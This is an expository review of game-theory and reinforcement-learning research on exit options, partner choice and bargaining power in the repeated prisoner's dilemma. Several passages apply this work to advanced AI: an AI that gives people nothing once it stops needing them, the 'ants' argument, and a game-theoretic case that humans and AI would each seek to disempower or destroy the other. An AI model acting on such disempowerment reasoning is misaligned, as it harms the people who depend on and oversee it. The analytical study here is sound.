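# Exit options and partner choice as sources of power in learned cooperation

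## Leaving, choosing a partner, and power over a partner

Researchers mostly study cooperation between partners who cannot leave each other. An experimenter pairs two people, or two learning programs, on a task in which each can gain by letting the other down, and watches whether they come to cooperate. In ordinary life, partners can often leave. Employees resign, and firms change suppliers. Some researchers therefore study agents (people or programs that act for a payoff) that have an exit option, the ability to end an interaction and take whatever is available outside it. Others give their agents partner choice, the ability to pick whom they interact with. An agent's outside option is what it gets if it leaves, which may be a fixed payoff or a new partner.

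An agent that learned to cooperate with a partner it could not leave may respond in different ways once it can leave. It may look for other cooperators and settle with them, drop a cooperative partner for one that offers higher rewards, or stay and start exploiting its partner if the partner has nowhere else to go. The pair's earlier behavior is not enough to predict which it will do, because an agent that cooperates out of need and one that would cooperate anyway can act the same way while neither can leave.

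This matters for AI because many hopes about advanced AI assume that AI systems will keep needing human labour and human-built infrastructure, so both sides will keep gaining from cooperation. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that such cooperation does not outlast the need. In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people leaves them as well off as they were before AI only while it depends on what they supply, or while they can impose losses on it that are large relative to what it can produce. Resources that go to people are resources the AI cannot use, so however much power it has to set the terms, it will give up at most what their cooperation adds to its output. If people add nothing and cannot impose losses on it, it gives up nothing.

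Partner choice does not protect the weaker side here, because a threat to leave works only for a party with something to withhold. Mohseni gives examples from biology and farming. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, the cell's usual energy supplier, after acquiring a pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. These cases illustrate the logic, but neither involves a partner that had learned to cooperate. Mohseni also assumes without proof that AI depends less on people as it becomes more capable. New kinds of human work could keep it dependent.

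### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each individual gets more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. One example is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon. Each resident does better by driving, because one car hardly changes the air, but all of them do worse if everybody drives.

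The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player case. Both players choose at the same time, and each receives the points shown here.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting, but if both defect they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns defecting on each other is also worse than cooperating, because it averages 2.5 a round. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues used these payoffs for the simulations in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*. Other researchers use slightly different payoffs, so point scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

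In a repeated game, a player can respond to a defection in the next round. The best-known strategy for this is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A player who always defects against Tit-for-Tat collects 5 once and then 1 in every later round. One who alternates between defecting and cooperating collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, steady cooperation does at least as well as either strategy when the chance of another round is at least two in three. This assumes that the same two players meet again. An exit option therefore lets a victim escape a defector, but it also lets a defector leave before the victim can respond.

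*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated in 56.1% of their decisions with a fixed partner and in 28.5% when the experimenters shuffled partners. This difference gives some idea of how much a lasting partner is worth. Most of the language models showed no comparable drop. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma fell from 93% to 88%, and Phi rose from 28% to 50%. These models may have responded little to whether they would meet the same partner again. If so, theories built on the threat of retaliation may describe people better than they describe language models.

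Many experiments on exit use reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error to raise their reward. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, used Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates the reward that each move will bring in each situation, including later rewards at a slight discount. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, occasionally makes a random one, and shifts the estimate towards what it then receives. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probability of each move directly, according to the reward that followed, without keeping such estimates. Neither method gives any weight to the partner's welfare, so these programs learn to cooperate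 only if it raises their own reward.

Cooperation often does not benefit a learner, even with a permanent partner. Anastassacos and colleagues found that two Q-learners in a fixed pair learned to defect every time, as did a larger group with random pairing. Russell and colleagues proved a similar result for learners without memory, whose whole strategy is a single probability of cooperating. Such learners cannot retaliate, so each cooperative move lowers the learner's reward now and does not raise it later. The population drifts to pure defection whether pairs always stay together or always split up. Cooperation benefits a learner only if its current actions change the behavior it meets later. A partner who retaliates can create this link, and so can a rule that makes leaving depend on the partner's behavior, such as Out-for-Tat (stay with a partner who cooperated, leave one who defected).

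### Four designs

"Freedom to leave" covers quite different arrangements, and a result from one need not carry over to another.

| Design | Can the new partner refuse? | What the mover knows beforehand | What the partner left behind gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving for a fixed payoff | There is no new partner | The exact payoff | Usually a fixed payoff too |
| Leaving for a random new partner | No | At most, what partners are like on average | Another random partner, if the design follows it at all |
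| Picking a partner who cannot refuse | No | The candidate's past moves | Its own turn to pick |
| Pairing by mutual consent | Yes | Its own past with the candidate | Whoever will accept it, possibly nobody |

The optional prisoner's dilemma is the simplest version of leaving for a fixed payoff. It adds a third move, exit, which gives both players the same fixed amount if either one chooses it. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) sets that amount between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, or roughly 2 on the scale used here. A cooperator whose partner exits therefore gets about 2 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

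This kind of exit does not produce cooperation by itself. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) analyzes a single round in a population where anyone may meet anyone, and the only stable outcome is that everybody exits. Defectors do better than cooperators, but exiting then does better than defecting, because it guarantees 2 while defectors earn 1 from each other. The 2025 paper describes a further step, in which cooperators replace the exiters and the cycle begins again. This is possible because two cooperators who meet still earn 3 each.

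Repeated play makes the size of the exit payoff important. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, let players end their association and live alone, and found that this option improves the prospects for cooperation only if living alone pays neither too much nor too little. If it paid more than 3 on the scale above, even a cooperating pair would split. If it paid less than 1, the victim of a defector would do better to stay and defect back, so a threat to leave would not be credible. *Cooperation in public goods games* (2017), on the many-player form of the dilemma, distinguishes leaving a game midway in response to a partner's defection from standing aside from the start on a small, fixed income, which is not a response to anything a partner did.

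Leaving for a random new partner is a gamble that can help only if potential partners behave differently. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, opting out leaves a player slightly worse off than a round of mutual defection would and brings a new opponent. If all players are equally rational, the new opponent behaves exactly as the old one did, and the player gains nothing by leaving. In the version that Russell and colleagues analyse, a fixed rule, rather than the learner, keeps or breaks the pair after each round and draws any replacement at random from the population. Only one member of the pair learns from the episode, so the equations do not track what the dropped partner loses.

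In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, each agent sees every other agent's last move and selects one agent to play a round with. The selected agent "cannot refuse to play", and there is no limit on how often others may select it. A reputation for cooperating therefore attracts both cooperators and defectors. An agent can protect itself by retaliating and by choosing well when its own turn comes.

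When pairing requires mutual consent, players can also refuse partners. Each of the thirty players that Ashlock and colleagues simulated kept a running average of what it had earned from every other player, made an offer to the one with the highest average, and turned down offers from anyone whose average fell below a tolerance level. A refused offer earned the proposer a refusal payoff, and a player who neither made nor accepted offers got a "wallflower" payoff. Choice helped cooperators find each other, but it also let predators find victims and keep them, as long as the predators defected no more often than the victims would tolerate. For example, a player who defects every third round still leaves a steady cooperator with an average of 2 points a round, twice the payoff for mutual defection. Refusal let the others shut out persistent defectors, but in some runs every player ended up alone.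 That happened when players were intolerant of defection, or when refusal and isolation carried only a small penalty.

Starting a relationship usually requires both parties' consent, but ending one seldom does. *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011) describes a design in which players propose links to one another and may cut existing ones. When cooperators are few, most new links lead to defectors, so a player may do better to stop searching and keep a few mediocre partners.

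In each of these designs, the experimenter can also give players unequal freedom. In one-sided exit, one party can leave and the other cannot. A captive partner has no way to leave, or nothing worth leaving for, so a player who is formally free to leave can still be captive.

### What an observer would record

Motives are hard to observe in learning programs, and nearly as hard in people, but moves are visible. Three facts about each encounter are enough to distinguish the main outcomes: the partner's last move, the mover's own move, and whether the partner could have left.

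Sorting occurs when a mover who cooperates stays with partners who cooperated on their last move and leaves those who defected, so that cooperators end up together. The definition has to include the mover's own move, because otherwise it would also count defectors who select cooperators. For example, about 2,500 episodes into training, the learners that Anastassacos and colleagues studied had become better at selecting agents who had just cooperated, but they mostly defected on them.

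Abandonment occurs when an agent leaves a partner whose last move was cooperation, and does so because another partner, or going alone, yields a higher reward. The agent may itself have cooperated until it left. Leaving counts as abandonment whether or not the partner could also have left, but a partner with a good outside option loses little, while a captive one loses everything the partnership was worth above being alone.

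A player exploits a partner by defecting when the partner cooperates and cannot leave, refuse the next round or retaliate effectively. If both players are free to leave, the same moves are an ordinary defection, to which the victim can respond. A roving defector, who defects once and then moves on to a new partner, also exploits the victim, because leaving removes the chance to retaliate.

Agents that remember only a partner's last move can mistake a Tit-for-Tat player who has just punished a defector for a defector. Anastassacos and colleagues observed that such players were less likely to be selected in the next round. Agents that avoid them appear to be screening out defectors, but they are avoiding the players who discourage defection by punishing it.

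Averages mislead more seriously, as an invented case with three agents shows. A must play with B, who always cooperates and cannot leave. C sits alone and earns 1 point a round. Over ten rounds A cooperates with B eight times and defects twice, so A earns 34 points, B earns 24 and C earns 10. The cooperation rate is 90%, or 18 of 20 moves. Now A gains the right to choose a partner. Rounds with C are worth double, and C can walk away, so A moves to C and both cooperate every time. Over the next ten rounds A and C earn 60 points each, while B, who never defected, sits alone and earns 10. The cooperation rate rises to 100%, and total points rise from 68 to 130. B's loss shows up only in B's own score, because the cooperation rate rises even if the idle agent's rounds count as failures to cooperate, from 18 in 30 to 20 in 30.

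Selection into play also affects published results. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019), in *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, surveyed 62 papers and concluded that an option to leave often raises cooperation among those who choose to play, while those who opt out do not learn to cooperate. Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, concluded that letting people decline a prisoner's dilemma raised welfare because intending cooperators were more willing to play, not because they could recognise and avoid defectors. Guido and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hauk and Nagel in which one player could force the other into the game. Defection was lowest when people could opt out, but many of the players forced into the game by a partner cooperated, and an average over willing players alone would have excluded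 them.

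## The view that freedom to leave brings cooperators together

According to one view, freedom to leave supports cooperation by changing who plays with whom. Cooperators stay together and defectors keep losing their partners, so nobody has to punish defectors. An early version of the argument concerned the choice of whether to enter a game. Orbell and Dawes reasoned that if people who intend to cooperate are more willing to play than people who intend to defect, cooperators will meet each other more often and earn more per encounter, possibly more than defectors. Two cooperators also produce more together than any other pair, so the freedom to stay out can raise total welfare.

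Freedom to leave can bring cooperators together even if nobody is good at spotting defectors, but only if cooperators are more willing to play. Orbell and Dawes (1991), in *A “Cognitive Miser” Theory of Cooperators Advantage*, suggested that this happens because people guess what a stranger will do from what they intend to do themselves. A cooperator therefore expects cooperation and wants to play, while a defector expects defection and stays out.

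Suppose that half of a population intends to cooperate, and that a game on the 5-3-1-0 scale takes place only if both players agree. Otherwise each gets 2.2 points. A cooperator who expects cooperation expects 3 points from playing and so has reason to accept, while a defector who expects defection expects 1 and has reason to sit out. If cooperators accept 90% of the time and defectors 10%, then 81% of the games that take place are between two cooperators, compared with 25% if everybody had to play. Including meetings where no game takes place, cooperators average about 2.4 points per meeting and defectors about 2.3. If everybody had to play, cooperators would average 1.5 and defectors 3. The option to sit out also raises the population average slightly, from 2.25 to 2.37.

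This advantage disappears easily. If cooperators accept 80% of the time and defectors 20%, defectors come out ahead again. Orbell and Dawes said it holds only under certain boundary conditions. The advantage also depends on players knowing little about each other. A defector who knew that half the population cooperates would expect 3 points from a random partner and would want to play, while a cooperator with the same knowledge would expect 1.5 and stay out. Orbell and Dawes defended the guess as reasonable in Bayesian terms, because a person's own choice is some evidence of what others choose. They thought cooperation could spread this way even in large, mobile societies where people do not meet again, once something else had started it.

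A reinforcement learner learns the value of playing from the rewards it receives, not by guessing from its own intentions what others will do, so it would soon discover that defecting on willing cooperators brings high rewards. For such learners, the case for freedom to leave has to rest on what they do after seeing a partner's move.

### How Out-for-Tat works

Tit-for-Tat is effective between fixed partners, but it may not be when relationships can be short. Hayashi (1993), in *From TIT-for-TAT to OUT-for-TAT*, held a contest of computer programs that could choose their partners and were paired only if they chose each other. Out-for-Tat, which gives first priority to its most recent partner unless that partner defected, did well. Hayashi described it as Tit-for-Tat applied to partner selection because it is also nice, simple, responsive and forgiving.

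Suppose a whole population follows the rule. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, where b is larger than c. Some players always cooperate, others always defect, and everybody starts with a random partner. After the first round, pairs of cooperators stay together and pairs of defectors split up. A cooperator who met a defector has lost c and gained nothing, and leaves. The defector has gained b but now needs a new partner. Everybody without a partner then pairs off at random. As this repeats, more cooperators settle into lasting pairs, so defectors make up a growing share of the players still looking, and a defector's next partner is more likely to be another defector.

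Russell and colleagues call this kind of partner switching "a weak form of ostracism". It is weak because the defector always finds another partner, who does not know what it did before and cannot refuse. But the defector cannot exploit the same cooperator twice, and it cannot reach cooperators who have found each other. A cooperator that leaves instead of retaliating also avoids further rounds of mutual defection.

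Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, worked out where this process ends if everyone, including defectors, follows Out-for-Tat. They assumed that each pair of cooperators also has a fixed probability of breaking up after every round. Cooperation can last if this probability is below (b − c)²/(b + c)². With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one in four, so pairs of cooperators must stay together for more than four rounds on average.

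When the probability is one in six, the population settles at about 82% cooperators if they start above about 18%, and cooperators die out if they start below that. The same equations imply that defectors, who are 18% of the settled population, make up about 46% of the players looking for a partner. Defectors play against a cooperator in about 54% of their rounds, while cooperators do so in about 88% of theirs. That difference is just large enough to offset what cooperators give up by cooperating, so both types earn the same payoff.

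Full cooperation is never stable in this model. If everybody else cooperates, a single defector always finds another cooperator when it loses its partner, so it earns 3 points every round while the others earn 2. Defectors then multiply until they meet each other often enough to lose this advantage. The sorting that protects cooperators depends on defectors being among the unattached players, so it is weakest when defectors are rare.

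Most earlier studies had combined the option to leave with other things that support cooperation, which made it hard to tell what the option contributed. In *Leave and let leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) studied the option alone and concluded that it is enough by itself to explain how cooperation evolves.

### Leaving weakens one kind of discipline and adds another

Freedom to leave also helps defectors, who can leave before their partners retaliate. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) simulated populations with and without the option to leave to see which effect is larger. Each population had 100 players, and each player's strategy was a small program that responded to its partner's moves by cooperating or defecting. In half of the simulations, the program could also leave after the first round. Players with higher payoffs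 passed on their strategies more often, and random mutations introduced new ones. Players knew nothing about a new partner's past, so reputation had no effect.

The researchers varied b from 1 to 6 times c, and the probability that a pair is not separated by chance from 1% to 95%. Averaged over all settings, cooperation was 42% higher with the option to leave than without it, and it was at least as high at every setting. The 42% is a relative increase, and its size depends on the range of settings. Graser and colleagues say it would have been larger if they had stopped at b = 5 and smaller if they had gone on to b = 7. The highest average cooperation rate they observed at any setting was 78.5%.

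When players can leave, no population that cooperates from the first round is stable, not even one that plays Tit-for-Tat. A newcomer can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner, earning b every round while the others earn b − c. Stable cooperation needs a hazing period, one or more opening rounds of mutual defection with each new partner, which lowers the payoff from repeatedly switching partners. These rounds reduce cooperation even when every partnership goes well.

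To explain why cooperation rose anyway, Graser and colleagues compared two strategies that differ only in how they respond to a defector. Both defect in the first round and then cooperate. If the partner later defects, one leaves, while the other stays and defects until chance ends the pair. When defectors are rare, staying works better, because a defector gets b once and then nothing for as long as the pair lasts, whereas a defector whose partner leaves can exploit somebody else. When defectors are more common, leaving works better, because the players who leave defectors stay with each other, and the defectors they have left mostly find other defectors.

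Leaving is usually better for the victim too. A player who stays to punish gives up the chance of finding a cooperator, so staying gives a higher payoff only if the next partner is very likely to be another defector. Graser and colleagues proved that, for all values of b and of the chance of continuing, staying is better only in populations where defection is already on its way to taking over. They also proved that wherever cooperation ends up winning, players who leave get higher payoffs than those who stay and defect.

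Cooperation in these simulations kept collapsing and recovering, with or without the option to leave, so average cooperation also depended on how quickly a population escaped universal defection. The option to leave adds a new way to escape. In a population of defectors, a player who defects and then leaves earns the same as everybody else, so this habit can spread by luck. Once it has spread, a newcomer can defect in the first round, stay, and cooperate only if its partner also stayed. Everybody else leaves, so a partner who stays must be another newcomer of the same kind, and the two can cooperate without either having risked anything. This escape works even if most pairs break up soon, unlike the one available to fixed partners.

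These results are the strongest evidence for this view in a setting where defectors can also leave. They concern strategies that spread because the agents using them do well, which is a different process from an agent changing its own behavior in response to rewards.

### When cooperation pays for a reinforcement learner

Russell and colleagues asked the same question about policy-gradient learners, which play a fixed number of rounds, called an episode, before each update. The learner receives these payoffs:

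| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | b | 0 |
| Learner defects | b + c | c |

Here b is what a learner gets when its partner cooperates, and c is the extra it gets by defecting, whatever the partner does. These are the payoffs Zhang and Graser and their colleagues used, with c added to each, so b and c mean the same in all three cases. The 5-3-1-0 payoffs do not fit this pattern, because defecting adds 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

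Under the version of Out-for-Tat in this model, a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Otherwise the learner gets a new partner, drawn at random from the whole population. Russell and colleagues proved that in an episode of two rounds, learners become more cooperative on average if

b × (variance of cooperation rates in the population) > 2c.

The variance measures how much agents differ in how often they cooperate. It is the average squared distance from the mean rate.

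In a population where half of the agents cooperate with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. A learner who defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability 0.5. A learner who cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, which happens half the time. A partner who has just cooperated belongs to the more cooperative half with probability 0.9, so it cooperates again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Otherwise the learner gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability 0.5, so on average its second-round partner cooperates with probability 0.66.

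Cooperating in the first round therefore raises this probability by 0.16, which is exactly the variance, and this increase gains the learner 0.16b. The learner loses c by cooperating in that round. Because it uses the same probability of cooperating in both rounds, it also loses c by cooperating in the second, when there is no later round to gain from. The gain has to exceed 2c, so b must be more than 12.5 times c.

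This condition is demanding because the variance of rates between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so b must be more than 8c in any population. (Russell and colleagues state that b must exceed 4c, which is true, but their condition implies the stricter figure.) With b = 3 and c = 1, the values in the example from Zhang and colleagues, cooperation cannot gain in a two-round episode. Cooperation does better in their example partly because pairs can last much longer than two rounds, and partly because defectors have to find new partners among the unattached, who are worse than average, while here a defector's next partner is as good as anyone's.

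Longer episodes relax the condition, because the last round, when cooperating cannot bring any later benefit, becomes a smaller part of the episode. For an episode of H rounds, the proof by Russell and colleagues implies that cooperation gains if b times the variance exceeds cH/(H − 1). In the example, b then has to exceed about 6.9c for ten rounds instead of 12.5c for two. An even smaller b can be enough, because the bound counts only the benefit in the next round and a good partner may stay for several.

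If all agents cooperate at the same rate, the variance is zero and cooperation cannot start. A partner who has just cooperated is then no more likely to cooperate again than a stranger is, so there is no benefit to keeping that partner. This holds whether the common rate is 10% or 90%.

The same condition explains why the population does not reach full cooperation. While cooperating is beneficial, every agent's cooperation rate rises towards 100%, so the agents become more alike and the variance shrinks until the benefit disappears. In the example with b = 20c, learning stops when the variance has fallen to 0.1. At that point, the more cooperative half cooperates about 95% of the time and the other half about 31%.

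All of this describes the average direction of learning, but individual learners also respond to luck, which makes them differ even if they started out the same. When Russell and colleagues started every agent at 50%, they got a group of cooperators just by raising the learning rate, the size of each update. Luck seems to have mattered in their main simulations as well. These had 1,000 agents, b = 3 and c = 0.1, and initial cooperation rates spread in a hump around 50% with a variance of 0.05. That made b times the variance 0.15, short of the 0.2 required, yet the population still split into a group that mostly cooperated and a group that mostly defected. The condition is therefore a poor guide to whether cooperation can emerge in a noisy population, though it does identify what helps cooperation grow.

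The opposite rule does just as well over two rounds, which is more awkward for this view. Under Reverse Out-for-Tat, a pair stays together only if both defected, and everybody else gets a new partner. This immediately separates two cooperators who have found each other, but a learner who defects risks being stuck with a defector, which lowers its expected reward in the second round by the same 0.16b. The proof requires that an agent's behavior affect the quality of its next partner, which can happen by keeping either cooperators or defectors together.

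The result does not depend on this particular way of learning either. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, studied agents that move towards the behavior of neighbors who earn more. The strength of the link between two agents equals the average of their cooperation rates and determines how much they interact. A full cooperator and a full defector therefore still interact, at half the strength of two full cooperators. Their equations imply that a full cooperator earns more than a full defector when the average cooperation rate exceeds c/(b − c), which is 25% if b = 5c and 50% if b = 3c. Cooperators gain partly because they play more, as Orbell and Dawes had suggested. Without random changes in behavior, all agents end up cooperating at the same rate, which is higher than it would be if all links were equally strong. Simulated populations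 could also settle into stable cooperation when behavior changed randomly.

### What the argument assumes

In all of these models, agents differ in how often they cooperate, but a cooperative move is worth b no matter who makes it. A player who has found a reliable cooperator therefore has little or nothing to gain by looking further, and such partners are rarely abandoned. If some partners could offer 2b, a player following Out-for-Tat would still stay with a cooperator who offers b, but an agent that cares only about its own reward would want to leave.

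The argument also holds only if everyone can leave. In the models of Zhang and Graser and their colleagues, either member of a pair can end it. Out-for-Tat protects a cooperator only because the cooperator can leave after one bad round. Otherwise, a defector could collect b + c every round and would have no reason to look for another partner. In the proof for policy-gradient learners, a fixed rule determines when partners leave. Simulations in which learners learn Out-for-Tat on their own reduce this concern, but they also start with partners who have the same options.

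Finally, a player who leaves needs somebody else to go to. These models give both the player who leaves and the player left behind a new partner before the next round, so a cooperator who leaves a defector loses nothing beyond what it lost in the round they just played. If finding a partner took several rounds, a cooperator would have to weigh those rounds against the defections it would avoid, and might do better to stay.

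## The view that freedom to leave gives power over those who cannot

Sorting protects a cooperator only if the cooperator can leave. According to a second view, freedom to leave gives a partner power over those who cannot. A partner with better alternatives can ask for more from a partner who has none and therefore has to accept.

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave this idea its general form in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom, because the same person can dominate one partner and give in to another. He therefore treated power as a property of a relationship. A depends on B more if A badly wants something that B can provide, and less if A can get it elsewhere. A also depends on B more if switching is harder, for example because a different job would mean a longer journey. Emerson defined A's power over B as the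 amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He proposed that this equals B's dependence on A, and that B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B.

This power exists even when nobody uses it, because it becomes visible only when A asks for something B would rather not do. Two partners who need each other equally may each have a great deal of power over the other, although neither dominates.

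Emerson illustrated the theory with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and who take turns deciding what to do. A third child, C, moves into the neighborhood and gets to know A but not B. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, and that B would say yes more often, even if none of the children understood why. By Emerson's equations, C's arrival lowers B's power over A but leaves A's power over B unchanged, because B needs A as much as before. The difference between the two, which Emerson called A's power advantage, therefore grows.

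B can close the gap by losing interest in playing, finding another playmate, or making the friendship more valuable to A, for example by giving A status. B can also team up with C, so that A has to deal with them together. Emerson saw organized labor as such a coalition. He also reported experiments in which people conformed less to a group if other groups accepted them, as the theory predicts.

### Partners who are no longer needed

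In the extreme case, one side stops depending on the other altogether. People who worry about advanced AI often compare this to our relationship with ants. When someone suggests that a very capable AI would trade with people rather than kill them, they reply that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, explained the reasoning behind this reply before criticizing it. The reasoning is that ants have nothing we want, and if they did, we could take it. Mohseni's model, in which an AI gives up nothing to people who add nothing to its output and cannot hurt it, formalizes the same reasoning.

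In their legal paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider human-level AI systems that make their own long-term plans and have goals people do not share. They start from a situation in which people and these systems can still harm each other, and use game theory to argue that, under present law, the two sides would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's best move, whatever the other does, would be to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would cause heavy losses.

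Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little. Economic rights would let people and AI systems make many small trades over a long time, and the gains from trade would far exceed the gains from war. Because each trade would be small, either side could gain only a little by cheating once, compared with all the trades it would lose.

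Grace argues that stealing is usually a poor substitute for trade. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase away other insects or look for leaks inside walls, but nobody can force them to. Grace estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. We don't hire them because we cannot tell them what we want or what we would pay. That obstacle would not arise with AI systems, which can communicate with people. A party that has lost all its power may therefore still have something to sell.

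Grace concedes that at some point AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do, and that people will then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. But this might happen long after AI systems become very powerful. Mohseni assumes that an AI needs people less as it becomes more capable. Grace and Mohseni disagree about how closely power and independence from people go together, and neither measures it.

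The argument from gains from trade also does little to show how the two sides would divide the gains. It gives the stronger side a reason to keep its partner, but no reason to pay the partner more than necessary. In Grace's own estimate, the price depends on what the ants could get without us. Sugar to feed a million ants would cost about $3 a day, and Grace raises the figure to $5 because the ants might otherwise do better by foraging for themselves.

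### How much a captive partner will put up with

In an invented example, A and B play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the 5-3-1-0 payoffs. B cooperates in every round, and A defects in a share x of the rounds. Both players are patient, meaning they care about their average over a long series of rounds. A then averages 3 + 2x points a round and B averages 3 − 3x.

If neither can leave, B can resist only by defecting too, and if A defects in return, both get 1 point a round. B earns more by continuing to cooperate as long as 3 − 3x is more than 1, so it has a reason to tolerate any x up to two thirds. At that limit, A earns 4.33 points a round and B earns 1, the same as if both always defected. If B could leave for a partner with whom it would earn 3 points a round, it would not have to tolerate any defection. The table shows how A's maximum depends on B's fallback, which is what B gets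 if it stops cooperating or leaves.

| B's fallback | Largest share of rounds in which A can defect | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | Two thirds | 4.33 | 1 |
| 2 | One third | 3.67 | 2 |
| 3 | None | 3 | 3 |

Each point added to B's fallback lowers A's maximum payoff by two thirds of a point. A's own exit does not affect this maximum, but it matters because B could also try to exploit A. If neither player can leave, B could defect in up to two thirds of the rounds while A puts up with it, and the payoffs don't determine which of them will be the exploiter. Once A can leave for 3 points a round, B cannot push A below 3. A can therefore exploit B because B has no exit, while A's own exit protects A from the same treatment. Emerson's example of the three children works the same way.

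However, A's freedom to leave does increase A's power over B if A can leave B with nothing. The fallback of 1 assumes that A stays and defects against B. If A can leave instead, B's fallback drops to 0, so B has a reason to tolerate almost anything rather than lose A.

The figures in the example are upper limits, and people put up with less in practice. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which each participant faced either a generous partner or an extortioner, whose strategy induces the other player to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the gains. The extortioners earned more than each person they played against, but they earned less than the generous partners did because people refused to cooperate fully with them. Refusing cost these people money, but it cost the extortioners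 more.

A captive partner also needs to see how often the other side will defect. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, one player in a repeated trust game could commit to a probability of cooperating, much like choosing x. The experiment compared partners who saw this probability with partners who saw only the resulting moves. Extortionate players got more cooperation when their partners saw the probability, but only if it was above 75% in one version of the experiment and above 50% in another. Exploiters may therefore get less cooperation when their intentions are unclear.

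### Whether a better exit raises one's share

Suppose again that A can leave for 3 points a round and that B's fallback is 1. A can get anything from 3 to 4.33, and theories of bargaining disagree about where in this range A's payoff will fall.

The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs, which are what they get if they fail to agree. If both disagreement payoffs are 1, each side gets 3, a gain of 2. If an exit raises A's disagreement payoff to 3 while B's stays at 1, and A can get 3 + 2x only when B gets 3 − 3x, their gains are 2x and 2 − 3x. The product is largest when x is one third, so A gets 3.67 and B gets 2, although A never uses the exit.

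The analysis of bargaining in *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) implies that an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. This is the outside-option principle, and Binmore, Shaked and Sutton considered it naive to treat the option as a disagreement payoff instead. If A already gets 3 and threatens to leave for 3 unless B accepts more defections, B can ignore the threat because A would gain nothing by leaving, so the split stays at 3-3.

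If A could leave for 3.5, its threat to leave would be credible, but B would only have to match that payoff. A would get 3.5 and B would get 2.25, whereas the Nash solution with 3.5 and 1 as disagreement payoffs gives A about 3.9 and B about 1.6. The results differ because in the Nash calculation, A gets its exit payoff if the players disagree. Under the outside-option principle, they stay together and earn 1 point each while they argue, and leaving is a separate decision that A makes only if it would get more by leaving.

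Binmore and colleagues ran a bargaining experiment to compare the two predictions, and the outside-option principle performed well against the conventional method. Some models imply that an exit can hurt the player who has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* analyzes a seller who does not know how much a buyer values the good. A buyer who values it little can show this by responding slowly. If the seller can sell on the open market instead, responding slowly becomes a worse signal, buyers who value the good highly become less willing to accept at once, and the seller may get less.

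Later experiments found that people use a better bargaining position, but less than theory predicts. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options together with the cost of delay, the chance of a breakdown and the order of moves. Their results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, although behavior tended to shift in the predicted direction. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this.

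Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, measured the shortfall by having 176 people at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. Before each negotiation, both people spent five minutes encoding words as numbers. Every word added 15p to a person's fallback, the amount they would receive if the pair failed to agree. One member of the pair usually had shorter words, so the larger fallback averaged 43% of the £10 and the smaller 26%. Some pairs made one simultaneous demand each, while others had about two minutes to exchange offers.

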